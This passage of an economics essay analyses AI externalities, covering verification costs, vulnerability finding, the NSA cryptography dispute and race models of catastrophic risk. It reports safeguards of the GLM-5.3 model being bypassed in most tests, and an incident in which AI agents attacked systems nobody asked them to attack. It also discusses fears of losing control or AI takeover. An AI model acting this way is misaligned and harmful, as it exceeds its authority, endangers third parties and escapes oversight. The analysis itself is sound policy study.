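*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model, in which an AI system pools people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. In this model, systems that specialise in one topic or community reliably improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

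The Stone Center's summary of the collapse model describes a drastic remedy, in which a temporary moratorium on AI agents lets shared knowledge recover and a permanent cap then limits the accuracy of their advice. The cap would deliberately worsen the advice people get about their health or savings to prevent an effect that nobody has measured. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible and argues instead for improving how people collect and share verified knowledge.

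In the original model, better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare, which supports that alternative. Governments could pay for public archives, open databases and question-and-answer sites. Developers could contribute too, since their AI models learn from these sources.

### The cost of checking machine-written text

AI has made it much cheaper to write a plausible article than to check one. Solove says that fiction and non-fiction journals are overwhelmed by AI-generated submissions, and that schools spend far too many hours on students' misuse of AI. He gives no totals. As an illustration, suppose a magazine receives 1,000 machine-written stories, and an editor paid $40 an hour needs 15 minutes to reject each one. The magazine would spend $10,000 rejecting stories that may have cost their senders a few cents each.

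The magazine could charge a $10 submission fee, which would make senders pay for the burden they impose. The fee would also discourage honest writers who couldn't afford it, so a deposit refunded for genuine submissions might work better. The magazine would still have to decide which submissions were genuine, and Solove calls AI detectors extremely unreliable.

False information creates a similar burden. Faivre and Cen count the time people spend checking AI output before they use it and the cost of correcting decisions based on errors. When a user checks a chatbot's answer for their own purposes, the effort is a private cost of using the service. It becomes an external cost when someone publishes a false claim and other people have to check it.

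Labels that identify machine-written text could reduce this work, especially if developers build them into their products. But people who want to deceive will remove the labels or use models that don't add them, and readers might then trust unlabelled text more than they should. Labelling reliable material, for instance by recording who wrote an article and who checked it, may help more because it would work even if forgers refused to take part.

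### Privacy and discrimination as rights

Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are poorly suited to some of these harms, even if the government could measure them. Suppose an employer's AI screening tool wrongly rejects 1,500 disabled applicants a year, and fixing it would cost $2 million. If the tax were $1,000 per wrongful rejection, the employer would owe $1.5 million, so it would pay the tax rather than fix the tool. If $1,000 covered the full harm, this would be efficient under the standard analysis. Faivre and Cen object that for some rights, any price wrongly implies that a certain amount of violation is acceptable. They add that some losses so far exceed any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise them.

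A higher tax could force the employer to fix the tool, but the government would need a reason to set it above the estimated harm. The usual estimates of harm also give less weight to people with less money, who may accept a smaller payment to give up the same protection. A legal right avoids this problem because a court can order the employer to stop, whatever payment the applicants would have accepted. The objection does not rule out all use of prices, since courts award money to victims of discrimination and regulators have to decide how much to spend on finding it.

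Enforcing rights can also make companies internalise costs. Solove wants AI companies to bear the costs they impose on others, and he expects training to become much more expensive if they have to protect the personal data they use. But a right that depends on individual consent would not protect Ben if Ana agreed to share her record. The law would also have to restrict what companies may do with the information, for example by barring an insurer from using Ana's record to set Ben's premium.

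## Cyberattack and cyber defence

An AI model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it creates both external costs and benefits. Whether it leaves third parties safer depends on which side uses it faster.

### How one skill helps both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend, such as read private files. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

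Defenders have to repair every dangerous flaw, because an attacker may need only one that is usable. But defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it.

Some of the harm and extra work falls on people who never used the model. Victims of attacks lose money or data. Maintainers of shared software have to check reports of flaws and write patches to fix them. Organisations then have to install the patches quickly, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

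Suppose, using invented figures, that widely used software contains 1,000 flaws. Without AI, attackers would use 100 of them over the next year, and each would cost outsiders $1 million. With AI, attackers find 400, but defenders can find and repair flaws too. If attackers are equally likely to find any of the 1,000, then

damage = flaws attackers find × share not yet repaired × damage per flaw

| Share repaired first | Damage to outsiders | Compared with no AI |
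|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400 million | $300 million worse |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million worse |
| 75% | $100 million | No change |
| 90% | $40 million | $60 million better |

Now suppose that defenders get the model first and repair 100 flaws a month, and that attackers strike as soon as they get it. A five-month head start leaves outsiders $100 million worse off than they would be without AI. Outsiders would break even if defenders had a head start of seven and a half months, or enough staff to repair 150 flaws a month.

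### Attacks and outages in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use AI agents in software designed for authorised security tests. They run it on cheap open models or buy model access from illegal resellers. Martin gives no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

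The NCSC put much of the blame on poor security. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI agents mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

Three weeks earlier, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Both accounts can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses. In that case, patching newly found flaws would have stopped few of the attacks.

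Some open models are close to the frontier. In August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability.

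Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only weak evidence that the model is harmless, because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. The rise that the NCSC described began at about the time of the release, but the timing alone does not show how much of it was due to the model and how much to the attack software.

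Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Nippon.com links many of the breaches to AI, but the total doesn't show which tools the attackers used or how much damage they did. The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks, because one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

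On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Governments and criminals attacked infrastructure long before they had AI agents, and the warning does not show how much damage AI has added.

Hurried patching can cause harm even without an attack. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports no evidence that a cyberattack caused them or that they were connected. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Only the NSA outage has a clear link to AI, because the US director of national intelligence attributed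 it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

None of this evidence shows how many attacks depended on a frontier model. The attacks most clearly linked to the leading closed developers are those that use illegally resold access, because these developers can try to detect the resellers and cut them off. They cannot cut off an attacker who runs another company's open model.

### Project Glasswing

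In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Most of the partners were organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

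*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes Glasswing as a voluntary trial that lets a developer learn about a model's risks before releasing it widely. In the paper's model, a developer does not choose the best amount of testing for society because it ignores part of the effect on other people. The description leaves out Anthropic's main stated purpose, which is to give defenders a head start. This can protect outsiders even if the developer learns nothing new about the model.

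Most of the partners' repairs are not public. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free, and publishes figures on that work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) report the totals for 2 November.

| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
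| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Reviewers had checked only about 17% of the findings, and about 94% of those were valid. The reported flaws include some unchecked ones, because some maintainers asked to see them immediately.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reporting only 217 flaws fixed. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported.

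The software's maintainers also rated many findings as less serious than Claude did. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, which was the aim of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that the Mythos model finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Outsiders need those details to check the results, but publishing them before users have installed the patches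 would help attackers.

Glasswing clearly helped some large organisations repair their own software. Estimating its external benefit would require knowing how many attacks it prevented, which nobody has shown. The head start it gave those organisations was also short. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September, about five months after the launch, that comparable models had arrived.

### Who pays to repair shared software

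A patch for open-source software is a public good, since any company can install it without paying. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, and the patch benefits far more people than have paid for the software.

Companies have a much stronger reason to repair their own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) contrasts the internal fixes with 629 patches in open-source projects. The figures may count problems of different seriousness, and a company can order its own staff to make a repair, but the contrast still fits the public-good argument. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in May, after business customers had used one of its tools to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three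 weeks. It said that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

By then, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software, which runs much of the web. The group that handles vulnerability reports for many JavaScript projects stopped all security work for nearly three weeks in September and October to give the volunteers a rest. Even so, September was its busiest month so far, with 34 published vulnerabilities.

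Reports of flaws that turn out to be harmless add to this burden. Cornelißen reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings, only one of which was a vulnerability, and a minor one. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. In effect, the developer saves itself the work of checking its findings and leaves it to volunteers.

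The scanning service partly avoids this problem because projects choose whether to join. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This spares overworked volunteers more reports but leaves their software with less help.

Anthropic pledged up to $100 million of free model use for Glasswing and about $4 million for open-source security, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Free model use helps people find flaws and draft patches, but it does not pay volunteers to check that a patch works on thousands of different systems.

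Maintainers will also soon have less time to fix flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. The company's reason, given in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), is that other people are increasingly finding the same flaws, so keeping them secret protects users for less time. Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will supply a patch where possible and allow longer for flaws that are hard to fix.

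### Whether to publish the cryptography findings

The same choice between secrecy and publication arises in cryptography, which protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The NSA also wanted any further research to be done by a small team working with the agency.

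Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses and told the government about them. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. It said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

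The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues for disclosing weaknesses carefully but against slowing the research that finds them, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others will soon find the same weaknesses, a pause gives them time to catch up and delays work on replacements.

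Suppose a weak system takes 24 months to replace, and attackers would take 18 months to discover the weakness themselves. Once they knew it, they would do $100 million of damage a month until the system was replaced.

| What the discoverers do | When attackers learn the method | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Now | $2.4 billion |
| Tell users to switch but keep the method secret | After 18 months | $600 million |
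| Keep the whole finding secret | After 18 months | $2.4 billion, but later |

The last row assumes that users start replacing the system as soon as attacks begin. If nobody noticed the attacks, the damage would be greater. Total secrecy would be best only if attackers were unlikely to find the weakness for a very long time.

The middle option works less well if attackers learn quickly. If they needed only one month, it would reduce the damage by just $100 million. Attackers can learn where to look from a warning, and some users won't replace a system without proof that it is weak. Outside researchers also need the details to check that the replacement is safe.

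Goldwasser and the two companies seem to disagree only partly about secrecy, since she wants careful disclosure and they have not stopped work. The sharper dispute is over the NSA's request. The agency protects US government systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it may value secrecy for reasons the public doesn't share. Outsiders don't know which systems are weak, so they cannot judge whether the companies are withholding too much.

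### The rules each factor supports

If effective defence depends on defenders getting access first, governments have reason to support limited releases like Glasswing. Such a release protects organisations outside the programme only while attackers lack a comparable model. Once attackers have one, withholding the closed model from a small hospital's security staff leaves the hospital weaker than its attackers. A more capable model can give defenders a new head start, but the choice of partners matters because organisations outside the programme face the same attackers without the same help. The resale of access is also a reason to require developers to check who their customers are.

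Other rules could speed up repairs by requiring software companies to supply security updates promptly and requiring organisations that hold other people's data to install them. Poor security creates its own externality, because customers bear much of the loss when a company leaks their records. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Minimum security standards would help against every attacker, including those who use open models or no AI. Very short deadlines could cause more outages, so the rules should allow time for testing where a failed update would endanger people.

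Shared software is underfunded, which is an argument for public funding or for a charge on the companies that profit from using it. Governments can also provide defence directly. Britain is developing Cyber Shield, a plan to use AI agents to find and reduce cyber risks across the country, according to ICAEW, the accountancy body.

Funding will do less good if maintainers spend it on sorting through bad reports. Cornelißen's small AI-assisted project checks every flaw before reporting it and supplies evidence. Maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The project sends far fewer reports than Anthropic, which may explain part of the difference in repair rates. Still, a duty to check reports before sending them would put that work on the party that chooses how many to send.

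Charging developers for the attacks themselves is harder. A tax on all AI security work would also discourage fixing vulnerabilities, and a tax on harmful use would require identifying the model behind each attack. Liability would require the same proof, and a single attack could cost more than a developer can pay.

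## Catastrophic risk and competition between developers

The largest negative externality that people attribute to frontier AI is the risk of a catastrophe, such as developers losing control of a very capable model. This risk is harder to measure than the losses from a cyberattack, which victims can add up, because the catastrophe may never happen.

A risk is a cost even when nothing goes wrong. If a company drives a lorry full of explosives past a row of houses, the residents would pay something to have it take another road. They bear that cost on the day of the trip, whether or not the lorry explodes, and the company pays them nothing for it. A rough value for the cost is

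expected external cost = added probability of disaster × loss to third parties

Suppose a developer releases a model a month early, and this adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost third parties $10 trillion. The expected external cost is $1 billion. Most probably the disaster won't happen, so nobody will sue and the early release will look like a success. People buy insurance because they will usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid a ruinous one, so $1 billion probably understates the cost of this risk.

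This calculation is weak because the odds are uncertain. If the added risk were one in 10 million, the cost would be $1 million, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to judge which figure is closer. The calculation should also include only the risk that the developer adds. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model a month later, the developer has brought the danger forward by a month, and the harm is the loss of a month in which people could have prepared.

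### Why shared danger does not stop a race

An AI developer could not escape a global catastrophe the way a factory owner can avoid smoke by living upwind. The developer's shareholders would lose their money and its staff might lose their lives, so it already seems to have strong reasons to be careful.

A developer has a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but a weaker one than the full harm would justify. Suppose three developers are worth $1 trillion each, and a catastrophe would destroy all three and cost the public $100 trillion. One of them can gain $20 billion by moving faster, but doing so would add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

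| Effect of one developer's decision to speed up | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Its gain from speed | +$20 billion |
| Its own loss from the added risk | −$10 billion |
| Its two rivals' loss from the added risk | −$20 billion |
| The public's loss from the added risk | −$1 trillion |

The developer makes a net gain of $10 billion, although the three companies together lose $10 billion and the public loses far more. If the $20 billion consists of profits taken from the rivals, the three companies together lose $30 billion. A developer that moves faster adds risk, and the hazard externality is the part of that added risk that the developer does not bear itself. Fear of death reduces the externality but does not eliminate it, because an executive who worries about their own family still counts only a few of the lives at risk. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, which weakens the threat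 of lawsuits.

The economist Wioletta Dziuda, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, points out that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had dropped out of the race, so each has a reason to stay in and try to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, when there are enough competitors, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though its expected value to them is negative.

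### The first race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety work takes time, so the developer with the highest c − s finishes first. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other developers, where e measures how much they mind losing.

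Suppose the leader's capability is Δ above its closest rival's, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing just under s − Δ, and that is also the rival's expected payoff from winning. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It holds back only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.1 and e of 0.5, the leader can set a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 would cut that to 20%. Reducing e to 0.125 with the lead still at 0.1 would have the same effect. A windfall clause, a promise by developers to share very large profits, is meant to reduce e.

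Each developer in this model chooses once, and no catastrophe can occur until one of them wins, so the model can't be used to estimate the value of a month's delay.

### How much delay a developer will accept

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the race between three developers over a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. A developer that uses less computing power for capability research takes longer to get through this period, so its safety researchers know more by the time its models become most dangerous.

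The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and 1.39 means 75%. Let V be the amount H would fall if all three developers delayed by one more month.

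The dollar figures here are illustrative, but they keep the proportions that Gan assumes. If there is no catastrophe, each of the three developers will be worth $1 trillion, and the one that becomes the commercial leader will gain a further $3 trillion. With equal chances of becoming the leader, each expects to be worth $2 trillion, and the three together are worth $6 trillion.

1. Under a common rule, all three wait a month. One of them still wins the prize, so as a group they lose only by receiving $6 trillion a month later. At a discount rate r of 0.25% a month, that costs $15 billion. The lower hazard is worth V × $6 trillion, so the wait pays if V is at least 0.25%.
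2. A developer that waits alone loses $5 billion from the later payment, which is 0.25% of its $2 trillion.
3. It also falls behind in the contest. Gan assumes that each month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ = 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. Falling one month behind lowers its chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points, which is worth $50 billion.
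4. Its own models cause only a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting alone lowers the total by V ÷ 3. To this developer, that is worth V ÷ 3 × $2 trillion.
5. It accepts the delay only if this benefit is at least $55 billion, so V must be at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

For N developers and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the general condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

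| Part of the racing threshold | Formula | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |

The hazard externality in this table covers only the harm to the other two developers. Gan's common rule is the one that would earn the industry the most, so it doesn't account for the public's losses in a catastrophe or its gains from getting better AI sooner. The rule doesn't determine how much risk is worth accepting for those gains.

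### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan calculates how fast the developers would move in several cases.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
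| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even a research share of 0.06% eventually allows substantial research, because the model assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. Over 69 months the total grows about 2,900 times, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than all the computing power the developers had at the start. If investors stopped paying for new chips when progress slowed, the 69-month period would be much longer.

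The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the upper end of a range. The large role of the contest is also partly an assumption, because Gan set κ at the value that makes racing developers choose a 50% research share. The 7.5% is therefore whatever the other two forces leave unexplained. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth. The card records described earlier, in which most customers left a provider within a year, suggest that a lead may not last. If κ were half as large, developers would spend 8% on capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

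Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hazard cut a racing developer needs for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the extra risk, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

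Because the two forces multiply each other, it makes little sense to ask which one causes the race, and the contest's share of the risk depends on which force is removed first. In the dollar example, a developer that counted all the hazard from its own research would accept a month's delay for a cut of $55 billion ÷ $2 trillion, or 2.75%. Because it counts only a third of that hazard, it needs a cut three times as large. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, most of the way to the common rule's 6%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, so the contest then accounts for much less of the reduction.

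Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of only 5% to 10% for catastrophe, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. If the probability is 10%, a month's delay at full speed would cut the hazard by 0.63%. Developers would need a cut of 0.75% to delay even if there were no prize for speed, so they would race without a prize. Under a common rule they would need only 0.25%, so such a rule would slow them down.

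The case for delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. In the 75% case, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds, a rate that Gan chose to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project. An extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 10.8% because researchers learn more, but adds 2.6% because people live with dangerous models for longer. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

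### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, three developers each choose a research share and keep it for the whole period. If one of them cuts its share to 0.06% on its own, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the prize is small compared with what the companies are worth without it, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and find that a firm's credible commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well.

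Companies can also watch each other and change course, which may let them restrain each other without a regulator. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, safety research advances at its own steady rate, and there is no danger unless the more capable firm gets ahead of it, at which point the hazard is constant or rising.

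Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 6%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms develop at full speed, each firm's profits grow by about 4% a year. If both slow to the pace at which safety advances, profits grow by 2%. If the hazard is constant, there are three possibilities.

| Annual hazard when ahead of safety | What the firms do |
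|---|---|
| Below 2% | They race, because the danger is smaller than the growth they would give up |
| 2% to 5% | They either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5% | They can keep pace with safety, but an all-out race is not stable |

The upper limit is 5% because a leader that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 10%. If the hazard is above 5%, even a short period of safety is worth that loss.

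In the middle range, both firms do better if both hold back, and each holds back because it expects the other to race if it cheats. This threat works only if cheating is detected quickly. When firms can hide new models until release, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts, and if detection takes too long, the firms stop holding back. Placing outside evaluators in each company would shorten that delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information could increase the danger, because a developer that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety. But developers in their model choose only once, so they can't use the information to punish cheating.

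Fudenberg and Koh's result gives some grounds for hope, but it depends on both firms knowing how dangerous their models are. If one firm believes the hazard is below the lower limit, it will race whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh also model only two firms and a safety threshold that both can see, whereas real developers disagree about what counts as safe.

### How the number of competitors matters

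More competitors make these races more dangerous, although economists usually welcome competition. With two developers, the research share in Gan's model is 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the research share reaches 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. Each new entrant reduces the part of the industry's hazard that a developer counts as its own, and adds a rival from whom it can take the prize.

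Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. It also makes the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make the outcome less safe in an industry with few developers. Mergers would leave fewer firms racing to build AGI, but they would also weaken the price competition that benefits customers.

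Competition has a better effect on ordinary mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or is fined. A safer chatbot reduces these losses and lets the agency take business from its competitors, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

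Suppose there are three deployers with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, they aim for a safety level about 29% above the one that maximises the industry's profit. That is still about 9% below the best level when customers' gains from cheaper services are also counted. The developer may invest too little in safety because its work helps every deployer but its fees capture only part of the benefit. Very strong competition can also leave deployers with too little profit to invest.

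Tsoy's results do not contradict Gan's, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. In both models, companies try to take business from each other. They compete on safety when customers or regulators can punish mistakes, and on speed when the harm would happen only once and affect every company.

### If developers published everything

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow developers as much as a common rule. If each developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so the contest and its hazard externality would disappear. With three developers, research by one would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as the same research by all three, and add a third as much hazard. Each developer would therefore weigh the whole industry's hazard against the benefit of arriving sooner, which is the same trade-off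 used to set a common rule. Knowledge spillovers normally lead companies to do too little research, but here the weaker incentive would help by slowing development.

In practice, developers are much less open than this. A developer that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and one that holds back its best ideas has a reason to race again. Developers would also need equal computing power, since Mertens and colleagues found that differences in computing power explain most of the differences between frontier models. Publishing would also help foreign rivals and criminals, whom Gan leaves out.

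### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results.

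The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from moving faster. Audits could make developers do more safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if a common rule also set the pace of development.

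Part of the problem is that racing developers respond to the extra safety by putting the other 75% of their computing power into capability research, which would leave none for customers. Developers can do this in the model only because Gan does not count revenue during the takeoff period. Real companies need that revenue to pay for chips, so the model probably underestimates what safety audits could achieve.

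The accord might also indirectly slow development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other back only if they can see what the other is doing, and outside auditors would be well placed to see this. However, the companies did not agree to publish the audit results, so their rivals may learn nothing from the audits.

### Amodei's call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom (Amodei, 2026).

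Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which made progress much faster. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would fall on third parties.

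The essay proposes three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Governments would help, because such agreements are legally difficult. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for a US law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

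In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that preserve its lead.

The race models suggest that developers' self-interest is a poor reason to dismiss the proposal. A common rule raises the developers' joint profits in Gan's model, and Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to neglect safety. A selfish developer could sincerely want a speed limit that would also protect the public. Its interests would be less likely to match the public's on details such as who has to comply and whether newcomers face higher costs than established companies.

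An agreement between rivals to slow down could also break competition law, since companies that restrict what they offer usually do so to raise prices. Gan distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output, and notes that less research would leave more computing power for customers. But customers would wait longer for better models, and Gan does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

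### Rivalry between states

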